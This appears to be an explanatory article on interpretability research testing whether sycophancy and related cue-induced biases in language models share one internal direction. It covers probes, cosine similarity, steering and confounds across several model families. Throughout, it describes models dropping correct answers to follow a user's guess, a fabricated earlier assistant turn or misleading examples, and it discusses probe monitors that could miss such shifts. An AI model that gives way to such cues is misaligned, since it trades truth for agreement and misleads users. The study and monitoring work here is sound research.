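# Testing whether different biases in a language model share one internal representation

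## Bias directions, and what it would mean for two biases to share one

A large language model's answers can depend on parts of the prompt that have no bearing on which answer is correct. For example, a model might answer B when asked which planet orbits closest to the Sun: (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars or (D) Earth. If the user adds "I think the answer is C" before the question, the model might answer C instead. It might also answer C if the user's guess is replaced with a fabricated turn, earlier in the conversation, in which the assistant chose C.

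Both failures are examples of cue-induced bias, a tendency to change a correct answer because of something in the prompt that is irrelevant to the question. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both cues. The two failures look identical in the model's output, since C replaces B each time, but they could come from one internal fault that either cue triggers or from two separate faults. To find out which, researchers look for a bias direction for each cue, a vector along which the model's internal activity differs with the bias, and then compare the vectors.

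### From hidden states to a bias direction

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token alone. A block reads the current list, computes another of the same length and adds it to what was there:

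$$h' = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list as it enters layer $\ell$, LN is a rescaling step, and MLP is the feed-forward block. The list at one token and one layer is called the hidden state, or activation. The running total that the blocks add to is called the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. The model computes its next token from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so that position is a natural place to look for whatever turned B into C.

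Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic, so treat a hidden state as a point in the plane and a direction as an arrow of length one. Collect questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, and ask them again with the user's guess added. A flipped pair is a question on which the model now gives the suggested letter; a resisted pair is one on which it keeps the right answer. Say that two flipped prompts leave the hidden states (2, 4) and (8, 8), and two resisted prompts leave (0, 0) and (4, 4). The flipped average is (5, 6), the resisted average is (2, 2), and the gap between them is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The recipe is the difference of means:

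$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}} \rVert}$$

All four prompts contain the guess, so the direction tracks the change of answer rather than the mere presence of the cue.

The same calculation gives a direction for the fabricated earlier answer. In this example, its resisted prompts produce the same two states as before, and its flipped prompts produce (6, 1) and (6, 3). The flipped states average (6, 2) and the resisted states average (2, 2), so the direction from resisted to flipped is (1, 0). We call the guess direction (0.6, 0.8) $g$ and the fabricated-answer direction (1, 0) $f$.

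### Probes and cosines

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by the matching number in a direction and adds the products to get one score, $s = h \cdot d$. The state (2, 4) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4 along $g$. The other flipped state scores 11.2, and the resisted ones score 0 and 5.6. The usual summary of such scores is the AUROC, the chance that a random member of one class scores above a random member of the other. The flipped prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a flipped and a resisted prompt (the exception is 4.4 against 5.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

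One can also use $g$ to predict flips caused by the other bias. The prompts that the fabricated answer flipped score 4.4 and 6.0 along $g$, which again gives 0.75, while their own direction $f$ gives 1. Cross-probe transfer is how well a direction learned from one bias predicts flips caused by another.

Cosine similarity compares the two direction vectors directly, without using the prompts. For vectors of length one, it equals their dot product, so $g \cdot f$ = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A strongly negative cosine still indicates a close relation because a vector and its negative lie on the same line, as *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains. Two biases with a cosine of −0.9 would share an axis, and pushing the model away from one would tend to push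 it towards the other.

Cosine and probe transfer measure different things. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes vectors that point the same way from vectors that make the same predictions on new data. In the toy example, the vector (−1, 2) has a cosine of only 0.45 with $g$ but separates the guess prompts perfectly, with scores of 6 and 8 for the flipped and 0 and 4 for the resisted. The direction $g$ itself reached 0.75. As a difference of means, $g$ does not account for how widely each class spreads. Both classes here spread along the rising diagonal, which has little effect on scores along (−1, 2).

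*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) adopts a framework in which properties that can change independently correspond to perpendicular directions only under an appropriate inner product (a rule for multiplying vectors). The ordinary inner product, which treats every coordinate alike, may not be the appropriate one. A cosine of 0.2 between two biases, computed with the ordinary inner product, is therefore fairly weak evidence about how they are related.

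### Steering

A probe only reads the hidden state, while steering edits it as the model runs, so the remaining layers compute from the edited version. The simplest edit adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction, $h' = h \pm \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtracting 5 units of $g$ from the average flipped state (5, 6) gives the average resisted state (2, 2), and adding 5 units to (2, 2) gives (5, 6).

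The other common edit is to project the direction out:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

This projection removes the state's entire component along $d$. The component along $g$ is 7.8 for the flipped average and 2.8 for the resisted average. After the edit, both averages are at (0.32, −0.24), so a probe along $g$ cannot distinguish them. The edit also reduces the flipped average's component to zero, below the resisted average's original 2.8, which is a reason to check how projection affects answers that were already correct.

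Cross-steering uses one bias's direction to reduce another bias. The average state for cases where the fabricated answer flipped the model's answer, (6, 2), has to move 4 units back along $f$ to reach the average for cases where the model resisted. Subtracting 4 units of $g$ instead moves it to (3.6, −1.2). This covers 2.4 of the 4 units along $f$, or 60 percent, which equals the cosine between $f$ and $g$. It also shifts the state 3.2 units along the second axis, where no correction was needed. If the rest of the network responded only to the amount of $f$, the cosine would determine the outcome of cross-steering in advance. Real layers transform their inputs nonlinearly, so the outcome has to be tested by experiment.

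Steering results also need careful interpretation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports that the direction that best predicts a concept is not the one that best changes it. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) distinguishes two claims that are often both called "causal". Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. In the paper's experiments, adding directions mostly worked, but removing them changed little. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) stresses that even a successful edit does not establish whether the unedited model relies on that direction.

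### Four hypotheses

The two biases might share a single direction. The guess and the fabricated answer would then both push the hidden state along it, and $g$ and $f$ would differ only because each comes from a limited sample of prompts. If one cue pushes harder than the other, the weaker cue should mostly flip questions that the stronger one also flips.

The biases might instead have a shared component plus a part specific to each. For example, the average of $g$ and $f$ is (0.8, 0.4). Adding (−0.2, 0.4) to it gives $g$, and subtracting the same vector gives $f$. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) applies this kind of split to two cues that endorse the same wrong answer, one attributed to a verified source and the other to a user. But any two directions can be split this way, and even the average of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The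 hypothesis would gain support if steering along the common part weakened both biases and steering along the remainder separated them.

Under the hypothesis of separate directions, the two cues act through unrelated parts of the hidden state. This can be tested with a double dissociation, a method that *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) takes from cognitive science. It requires showing that an intervention on either behaviour leaves the other intact. Showing this in one direction is not enough, because if steering along $g$ fixes the guess bias and leaves the fabricated-answer bias unchanged, the second bias may just be harder to change.

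The remaining hypothesis is that the two biases have separate directions that feed a common later step. Suppose the user's guess moved the hidden state only along the first axis and the fabricated answer moved it only along the second, and a later layer added the two coordinates and switched the answer from B to C once the total passed 4. A guess that produces the state (5, 1) has a total of 6, so the answer flips to C. Subtracting 3 units along the second axis, the fabricated answer's direction, changes the state to (5, −2), with a total of 3. The answer returns to B, even though the cosine between the two directions is zero. If the layer instead counted only positive amounts, (5, −2) would still total 5 and the answer would stay wrong, but adding along the second axis could still cause flips. Under this hypothesis, adding a direction is therefore a more dependable test of crossover than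 subtracting one.

| Hypothesis | Cosine | Cross-probe transfer | Cross-steering | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Near 1, apart from estimation error | As good as the bias's own probe | As effective as the bias's own direction | The weaker cue flips mostly a subset of what the stronger one flips |
| Shared component plus specific parts | Clearly above 0, below 1 | Above 0.5, below the bias's own probe | Partial; the bias's own direction works better | Flipped questions overlap, and each bias has some of its own |
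| Separate directions | Near 0 | Near 0.5 | No better than a random direction | No more overlap than question difficulty explains |
| Separate directions, common later step | Near 0 before the step, higher after it | Near 0.5 before the step, better after it | Can work despite a low cosine | Can look just like one shared direction |

The behaviour column gives the weakest evidence of the four. If a model only just gets a question right, almost any pressure may change its answer, so two unrelated biases will change the answers to many of the same questions.

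A low cosine at one layer cannot distinguish the last two rows. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, note that distinct geometry does not establish that a model uses two features independently, so they turn to steering. For example, the refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) are geometrically distinct, yet steering along any of them gives much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. But two vectors that steer equally well may still be different vectors, because *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a random perpendicular component to a steering vector barely changes its effect. No single column identifies a row, so an argument for one hypothesis needs several columns to agree.

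### What depends on the answer

A developer might want to monitor a model in use with a probe that scores its hidden states and raises an alarm when a cue seems to be changing the answer. If the biases share one direction, a probe trained on users' guesses would also catch fabricated earlier answers, planted facts and mislabelled examples. If they have separate directions, the probe would miss these other cues, and the lack of alarms would wrongly suggest that the answers were unaffected.

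Correcting one bias may not correct another. Kumar and Chopra warn that a model trained not to defer to users can still defer to a misleading verified source, such as a search result, and conclude that developers have to test for the two failures separately. When directions differ, using both can also reduce bias more than combining them into one. On a Llama model, Baez and colleagues reduced sycophancy further with two vectors than with one combined vector.

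"Sycophancy" usually means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of the truth. Agreeing with a user's wrong guess fits that definition. A fabricated earlier answer contains no opinion of the user's, so whether following it counts as sycophancy depends partly on whether the same thing happens inside the model. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that behaviours with the same label, even agreement and praise, do not necessarily share a mechanism. According to Jain and colleagues, two models with the same sycophancy score may therefore fail for different reasons and need different fixes.

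Most earlier studies examined one behaviour in one model, so they cannot show whether an overlap comes from the biases or from the model. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues studied the question systematically across seven biases and five model families (a family is one developer's line of models): Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. They computed the directions with the same difference-of-means method in every family, then compared them by cosine and by probe transfer. In two of the models, they also used each bias's direction to steer the other biases.

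## Choosing the biases and labelling the prompts

A difference-of-means direction is computed from two groups of prompts, and the rule that sorts prompts into those groups determines what the direction represents. Three papers from 2026 compute directions for biases in language models, and each uses a different rule.

### Three contrasts

Gupta and colleagues put the cue in every prompt and sort the prompts by whether the model gave in or resisted. This is an outcome contrast, like the earlier worked example, so the presence of the cue cancels out.

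Kumar and Chopra use a presence contrast, which sorts prompts by whether they contain the cue. Each trivia question comes in a neutral version (N), a version with a note saying that a verified source gives the correct answer (C), and a version in which the source gives a wrong answer (W). Their "authority direction" combines the two shifts away from neutral:

$$v = \frac{(\mu_C - \mu_N) + (\mu_W - \mu_N)}{\lVert (\mu_C - \mu_N) + (\mu_W - \mu_N) \rVert}$$

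Including correct endorsements keeps the direction from simply representing a wrong answer. To compare a source with a user, Kumar and Chopra compute two further directions, wrong source minus neutral and wrong user minus neutral. None of these labels depends on the model's own answer. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that the contrast captures the addition of an endorsement as well as its authority.

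In their tests, Gemma-4, a Google model, followed the note's wrong endorsement on 476 of the 757 questions it had answered correctly without the note. But the direction computed from correct and wrong endorsements together mostly encoded the presence of a note. Directions computed from each kind alone were almost identical (cosine about 0.99), and steering along the combined direction gave little control over whether the model complied.

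*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts with contrasting instructions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task and a short paragraph of "reasoning guidance" about a mental shortcut, such as judging a project by similar past projects. The guidance encourages the model to trust the shortcut in one prompt and to doubt it in the other. The label comes from the guidance, so a "trust" prompt counts as biased even if the model answers it well.

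Cosines from these designs are not comparable. For example, suppose that any added note moves the hidden state 3 units along a first axis. A user's guess that changes the answer also moves the state 2 units along a second axis, while a verified source that changes the answer also moves it 2 units along a third. Each cue changes the answer half the time. A presence contrast then gives average shifts of (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.9. An outcome contrast on the same prompts gives (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which have a cosine of 0.

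Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions have cosines between 0.90 and 0.995, yet in three models removing either one mainly affected its own cue. They suggest, as an interpretation rather than a finding, that a large shared component tracks the presence of an endorsement while a small remainder produces the cue-specific effects. A cosine of 0.9 between two outcome contrasts would be much better evidence that the model gives in to two biases in the same way. The outcome contrast is the right choice for testing this, but it only works if the model gives in on some prompts and not others.

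### Seven biases and four datasets

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of cues. Huang and colleagues study four groups of biases (judgement, information processing, social and response biases) and take the prompts for each group from a different dataset. For example, their social prompts come from a set of questions about stereotypes, and their response prompts come from a set of opinion-survey questions. If two of their directions differ, the difference could come from the datasets rather than the biases.

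Gupta and colleagues avoid this by pairing each of six biases with the same four datasets: MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). A seventh bias has a single dataset of its own, for a total of 25 sources, or pairs of one bias and one dataset.

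The biases come from a benchmark that Chua and colleagues published in 2025. The examples below illustrate the biases but are not taken from the benchmark. All but one use the earlier question about which planet orbits closest to the Sun, where B (Mercury) is correct and the cue points to C (Mars).

| Bias | Cue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer | The user offers a guess | "I think the answer is C" |
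| Distractor Argument | A plausible-sounding but irrelevant argument for a wrong answer | Mars must be the answer because more rovers have landed there than on any other planet |
| Distractor Fact | A true but irrelevant statement that points to a wrong answer | Mars has the tallest volcano in the solar system |
| Wrong Few-Shot | Solved examples with wrong labels | Several earlier questions, each wrongly marked C |
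| Spurious Few-Shot Squares | Solved examples in which a surface feature goes with the wrong letter | Earlier questions that end in the word "squares" have the answer C |
| Spurious Few-Shot Hindsight | Solved examples that reward judging by results | In the examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost; the new question describes a good bet that lost |
| Post Hoc | A fabricated earlier turn in which the assistant has already answered | The assistant appears to have chosen C |

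Gupta and colleagues left out two of the benchmark's biases. In Positional Bias, the model judges responses instead of answering a multiple-choice question. Are You Sure is a five-turn dialogue that includes a fabricated assistant turn with a long argument for retracting an answer. That written reasoning does not fit a test of immediate answers.

Some of the remaining biases resemble each other. Suggested Answer and Post Hoc both give the model an answer letter, and three of the biases work through solved examples. This overlap is useful because a test for shared mechanisms should include both pairs of biases that look alike and pairs that look different.

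### From answers to labels

Gupta and colleagues changed the benchmark's prompts to ask for a single letter with no explanation, instead of written reasoning. They ran each prompt through the model once, read the probabilities of the letters A to P as the next token (counting each letter with and without a leading space), and took the most probable letter as the answer.

The results may not carry over to models that reason in writing before answering. In a pilot with written reasoning, the same authors found directions that were much weaker and largely perpendicular to those from single-letter answers.

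Kumar and Chopra asked for one-sentence answers instead of multiple choice, partly because a model might recognise multiple choice as a test and ignore the cue. But sentences need a program to score them, and the program makes mistakes. In one steering run, an OLMo model answered that Barack Obama was born in 1959 and then added "Born in 1961", and the program counted the response as correct.

For labelling, Gupta and colleagues pair every cued prompt with an uncued version that has the same question and the same options. Let $c$ be the correct letter, $t$ the letter that the cue suggests, $a_u$ the model's answer without the cue and $a_b$ its answer with the cue. Then:

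- a pair is flipped if $a_u = c$ and $a_b = t$;
- a pair is resisted if $a_u = a_b = c$.

On the planet question, a change from B to D fits neither definition, because the cue changed the answer but not to the suggested letter. The authors drop every pair in which the model was already wrong without the cue, since otherwise the flipped group would include questions the model cannot answer. They also drop pairs in which the cue suggests the correct letter, because following the cue would then look the same as ignoring it.

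These rules leave 5,953 flipped and 6,733 resisted pairs on Llama, and 3,677 flipped and 11,906 resisted pairs on Qwen. Adding up the paper's counts for each dataset gives the following totals by bias, with flipped pairs before the slash and resisted pairs after it:

| Bias | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer | 896 / 1,752 | 378 / 2,480 | 918 / 1,199 |
| Distractor Argument | 753 / 598 | 1,025 / 494 | 866 / 242 |
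| Distractor Fact | 368 / 2,106 | 403 / 2,393 | 1,315 / 770 |
| Wrong Few-Shot | 1,091 / 957 | 320 / 2,376 | 1,147 / 774 |
| Spurious Few-Shot Squares | 863 / 567 | 746 / 2,068 | 761 / 799 |
| Spurious Few-Shot Hindsight | 33 / 27 | 8 / 14 | 0 / 88 |
| Post Hoc | 1,949 / 726 | 797 / 2,081 | 2,139 / 28 |

The ranking of the biases differs across models. Distractor Fact flips 15 percent of the retained pairs on Llama and 63 percent on OLMo. The retained questions differ too, because each model's set includes only questions it can answer without help. Even within Qwen, the rules leave 2,858 pairs for Suggested Answer but only 1,519 for Distractor Argument.

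### When one outcome is missing

OLMo's answer flipped on about 99 percent of its retained Post Hoc pairs. HellaSwag and LogiQA have no resisted prompts, and TruthfulQA has only two, which is below the minimum for computing a direction. OLMo's Post Hoc direction must therefore come from MMLU alone, by comparing the average of 807 flipped prompts with the average of only 26 resisted ones. Any cosine that involves this direction depends on those 26 prompts, and there is no other usable dataset on which to test the direction.

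OLMo's answers never flipped under Spurious Few-Shot Hindsight, and most pretrained base models rarely flip on any of the seven biases. A presence contrast would still produce a direction in these cases, since it needs only prompts with and without the cue, but that direction would not capture what changes inside a model when its answer flips.

Small groups are a problem even where both outcomes occur. On LogiQA, Llama resisted Post Hoc 14 times and gave in 202 times. An average over 14 hidden states can easily reflect the topics of those questions.

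### When the probe detects an instruction

A large and balanced set of prompts can still give a misleading direction. Huang and colleagues first compared prompts that contained a bias trigger with control prompts that added an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts. They trained linear probes to tell the two kinds apart in two 80-layer models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Accuracy averaged more than 99 percent across the layers, and in one case the probe was perfect at layer 0, where a model has barely begun to process meaning.

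The probes had learned to detect the added instruction, which appeared in only one class and was easy to read from the last token's hidden state. The authors saw another warning sign when the probes scored 100 percent at the best layer for each of 30 different judgement biases. The usual statistical checks did not expose the problem. The probes succeeded on held-out prompts, and their accuracy fell to about 50 percent when the authors shuffled the labels, but these results confirm only that the two classes differ in some way.

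Huang and colleagues then switched to the instruction contrast. Both versions now carry guidance with the same heading, and both mention the shortcut, so a probe can no longer succeed by detecting whether an instruction is present. For biases that depend on the order of options, they also matched the number of tokens.

The redesign removes that fault, but a probe could probably still succeed by recognising wording, because each version has its own fixed phrases, such as "do not reliably". Accuracy averaged over all layers stayed between 93.8 and 99.8 percent. For the judgement biases it was 99.82 percent, so even if the other 79 layers were perfect, layer 0 must have reached at least about 85 percent. Huang and colleagues treat near-perfect accuracy in early layers as a sign of a surface cue, and by that standard their redesign is still suspect.

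The paired guidance also does not always contrast as intended. In the pair about vivid events, even the "trust" version contains a warning against the bias, that such events "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are".

The authors conclude that the new probes detect how the model represents bias, but the probes may only detect which guidance the model received. In the steering controls, random directions reduced bias about as much as the learned ones, so these controls don't rule this out. A stricter test would train the probes on some phrasings of the guidance and evaluate them on others.

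### What to hold fixed across biases

An outcome contrast avoids this error because flipped and resisted prompts contain the same kind of cue. But the two groups can differ in other ways, and if they differ in the same way for two biases, the directions will look related even if the biases are not.

Answer letters are one possible confound. Suppose the cues in a dataset often suggest C while the correct answer is often A. The model then mostly answers C on flipped prompts and A on resisted prompts, so every bias's direction includes some preference for C over A. Balancing the letters within each group removes this preference. When Gupta and colleagues did so, their probe results changed little.

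Prompt length matters most for presence contrasts, because adding a cue also adds tokens. Kumar and Chopra checked for this with a placebo, a plain factual note padded to the same length as the source's endorsement. Steering with a direction computed from the placebo flipped at most 2.9 percent of answers. In an outcome contrast, both groups have the cue, so its length largely cancels within a bias. Length still differs between biases, because a prompt with several solved examples is much longer than one with a single guess.

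The hidden states should also come from the same token position. Gupta and colleagues always use the last token of the prompt. Kumar and Chopra choose the position and layer separately for each model, which may find a stronger signal but makes their models harder to compare with each other. In their main comparison, the source's note comes before the question and the user's claim comes after it, so the two cues differ in placement and wording as well as in who is speaking. To separate these factors, they repeat a related steering test with three wordings and with both cues in the same place, and the effect has the same direction each time.

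Using the same questions for every bias prevents differences between datasets from being mistaken for differences between biases, but it can also create false overlap. Suppose that hard questions sit 4 units along a first axis and easy ones sit at zero, and that the model's answers flip only on hard questions, whatever the cue. One bias moves flipped states 3 units along a second axis, and the other moves them 3 units along a third. The flipped-minus-resisted differences are then (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3), which have a cosine of 0.64, even though the only thing the biases share is that both flip answers on hard questions.

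To remove the effect of difficulty, one could subtract each question's uncued hidden state from its cued one before averaging. In the example, this leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which have a cosine of zero. Another option is to compare only questions that flip under one cue and resist the other. Computing the two directions from separate sets of questions would stop the two averages from sharing chance features of particular questions, but it would not remove the effect of difficulty, because the hard questions in each set would still flip.

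Gupta and colleagues only partly addressed the problem. They used separate training and test questions when they combined several biases into one direction and tested it on another bias, but they describe no such separation for their pairwise cosines. They also gave the uncued questions to base models and tested whether the hidden states separated the questions on which the corresponding instruction-tuned model flipped from those on which it resisted. Averaged over four model families, the AUROC for each bias was between 0.48 and 0.54, so the hidden states showed little sign of question difficulty. However, the directions they compared came from other models.

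Qwen was again the exception. In its base model, the uncued prompts separated the two groups about as well as the cued ones did, which suggests that the questions themselves accounted for the separation. In its instruction-tuned version, Suggested Answer, Distractor Fact and Wrong Few-Shot each flip only 12 to 14 percent of the retained pairs, which is unusually low. If the flipped pairs are mostly questions that Qwen only just gets right, the three flipped groups will contain many of the same questions, and their directions will overlap for that reason alone.

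## Extracting one direction per bias and checking that it is reliable

Two bias directions are worth comparing only if each one measures its own bias. If both are mostly noise, their cosine similarity will tend towards zero, and the biases will look separate even if they share a mechanism. In a Llama layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. If both directions pick up the same irrelevant feature, such as a preference for one answer letter, their cosine will be high and the biases will look related when they are not.

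### From sources to biases

Gupta and colleagues compute one direction for each source (one bias on one dataset). For each prompt, they join the last token's hidden states from every layer into a single vector, which for Llama has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers. They then apply the difference-of-means formula to the vectors from the source's flipped and resisted prompts to get its direction, $d_s$.

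The direction for a bias $B$ is the average over its datasets, rescaled to length one:

$$d_B = \frac{\sum_{s \in B} d_s}{\lVert \sum_{s \in B} d_s \rVert}$$

Each $d_s$ already has length one, so every dataset counts equally in the average. In Llama, Suggested Answer has 1,135 usable pairs from HellaSwag and 209 from LogiQA, yet each dataset makes up a quarter of the average. This stops the largest dataset from determining the result, but it also gives a noisy direction as much weight as a precise one. For example, Llama's LogiQA direction for Post Hoc counts for a quarter even though it uses only 14 resisted prompts.

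### Class averages or probe weights

A difference of means uses only the two class averages. The main alternative is logistic regression, which models the probability of a flip as $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training sets $w$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and $w$ then serves as the direction.

These weights depend on how the prompts spread around their averages. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds with the same spread, logistic regression with unlimited data arrives at

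$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{flipped}} - \mu_{\text{resisted}})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes, a matrix that records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. For the four guess prompts in the earlier two-number example, the calculation is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 13 & 10 \\ 10 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 5.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

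Rescaled to length one, this vector is about (−0.59, 0.81). Like the vector (−1, 2) in that example, it separates the two groups perfectly, but its cosine with the difference of means $g$ is only 0.29.

On real activations, the two kinds of direction agree in some cases but not in others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports average cosines between them of 0.94 to 0.99 where the classes separate well, and 0.80 where the classes overlap more. Sadeghi and Becker found cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 between covariance-adjusted probes and the mean difference, although their best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so good separation doesn't guarantee agreement. The strength of the covariance adjustment probably matters too, since a weaker adjustment leaves the probe closer to the mean difference.

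The choice of method also affects steering. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker's best probe changed the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. Gupta and colleagues use the difference of means for both prediction and steering, which may make their predictions somewhat less accurate. Researchers need to use the same method for every bias, because otherwise a low cosine may reflect the difference in methods.

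### Leaving out a dataset

A fair test uses prompts that were not used to compute the direction, and a random split of the prompts is not strict enough. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained a logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B activations to detect malicious prompts. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training.

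Gupta and colleagues therefore use a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test. For example, to test Suggested Answer on LogiQA, they average its directions from the other three datasets and score the LogiQA prompts along that average direction. Six biases with four datasets each give 24 tests per model, except for OLMo, which has 20 because it almost never resists Post Hoc. The five models have 116 tests in total. Spurious Few-Shot Hindsight can't be tested this way because it has only one dataset.

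In all 116 tests, the AUROC was above the average for 50 random directions, which is about 0.5. The averages over datasets are:

| Bias | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested Answer | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Post Hoc | 0.86 | 0.83 | – | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Distractor Fact | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Distractor Argument | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
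| Wrong Few-Shot | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Spurious Few-Shot Squares | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A meaningless direction would beat the random average about half the time, so a single success is weak evidence. Succeeding in all 116 tests is very unlikely to be luck, but some directions are still weak. Llama's direction for Spurious Few-Shot Squares ranks a flipped prompt above a resisted one only 61 percent of the time, and Mistral's direction for Wrong Few-Shot does so 60 percent of the time. Some tests are also small. Llama's LogiQA test for Spurious Few-Shot Squares has 82 flipped and 28 resisted prompts, so a meaningless direction would typically score about 0.06 above or below 0.5.

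The LODO test cannot detect a confound that all four datasets share. Question difficulty and the distribution of answer letters are two possible confounds of this kind.

### One layer or all layers

A prompt's score along a joined direction is the sum of one score from each layer, so layers that carry no information about the flip only add noise. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the LODO test on each layer separately, the best single layer did better than all layers together. In Llama, layer 17 of 32 had a mean AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the joined direction. In Qwen, layer 20 of 28 had 0.85, compared with 0.82.

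These gains are probably a little too high, because the authors chose the best layer using the same test results. But the peak fell between 55 and 74 percent of the way through the network in all five instruction-tuned models, a pattern too regular to be produced by chance alone.

The choice of layer also affects comparisons between biases. The cosine of two joined directions is a weighted sum of their cosines in the individual layers. If two biases had a cosine of 0.8 in half of the layers and 0 in the rest, and all layers had equal weight, the joined cosine would be 0.4. Using one layer avoids this dilution, but both directions must come from the same layer because the coordinates of different layers may not correspond.

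### Balancing the answer letters

To check that their directions do not simply track answer letters, Gupta and colleagues discarded prompts until each suggested letter appeared equally often among the flipped prompts and each correct letter appeared equally often among the resisted prompts. They then recomputed the directions and repeated the LODO test.

The change in mean AUROC ranged from −0.032 to +0.041 across models, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The balanced directions had average cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with the originals. These results rule out a preference for particular letters as the main explanation, although it could still contribute slightly. The control also covers only part of the data, because each letter needed at least three flipped and three resisted prompts. Only 11 of Llama's 24 tests met that condition, and most of the sources that failed it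 came from TruthfulQA.

### Steering within the same bias

A direction that predicts flips might not influence them, so Gupta and colleagues test this by subtracting $\alpha$ times the LODO direction from the last token's hidden state at every layer. They measure recovery, the share of flipped answers that the subtraction corrects, and preservation, the share of correct answers that it leaves correct.

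They tried seven strengths from 0.1 to 8. For each model, they chose the strength with the highest average recovery among those that kept average preservation at 90 percent or more. For comparison, they used a random direction at the same strength.

| Model | Recovery | Preservation | Strength $\alpha$ | Recovery compared with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.1% | 94.8% | 4 | 4.3 times |
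| Gemma | 14.6% | 97.7% | 8 | 13 times |
| OLMo | 15.7% | 92.8% | 0.25 | 9.9 times |
| Llama | 7.4% | 96.4% | 0.1 | 31 times |
| Mistral | 13.2% | 90.4% | 0.1 | 8.9 times |

The strengths can't be compared across models because their hidden states differ greatly in size. The ratios in the last column can also be misleading. Llama has the highest ratio despite the lowest recovery, because a random direction recovers only about 0.2 percent of its flipped answers. Llama's recovery also depends heavily on the preservation requirement, since it averages 29.2 percent at a strength of 0.5.

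Directions applied at equal strength can disturb a model by different amounts. On prompts without a cue, accuracy was 94 to 98 percent with the bias directions and 99 percent with random directions. The bias directions therefore disturb the models more, which could account for some of the recovered answers. Sadeghi and Becker control for this better by comparing directions at strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. However, Gupta and colleagues also found opposite effects that general disturbance would not explain. Subtracting the direction lowered the rate of suggested answers by up to 42 percentage points, and adding it raised the rate by up to 7.

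### When decoding and control come apart

An accurate probe can give a poor steering direction. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions and then had the user object, for example with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They trained logistic probes to tell cases where the model dropped a correct answer from cases where it did not, and steered along the probes' weights. They did this in the residual stream, in the feed-forward blocks and in individual attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block). The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong after the objection:

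| Edit | Gemma-3 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, feed-forward blocks | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
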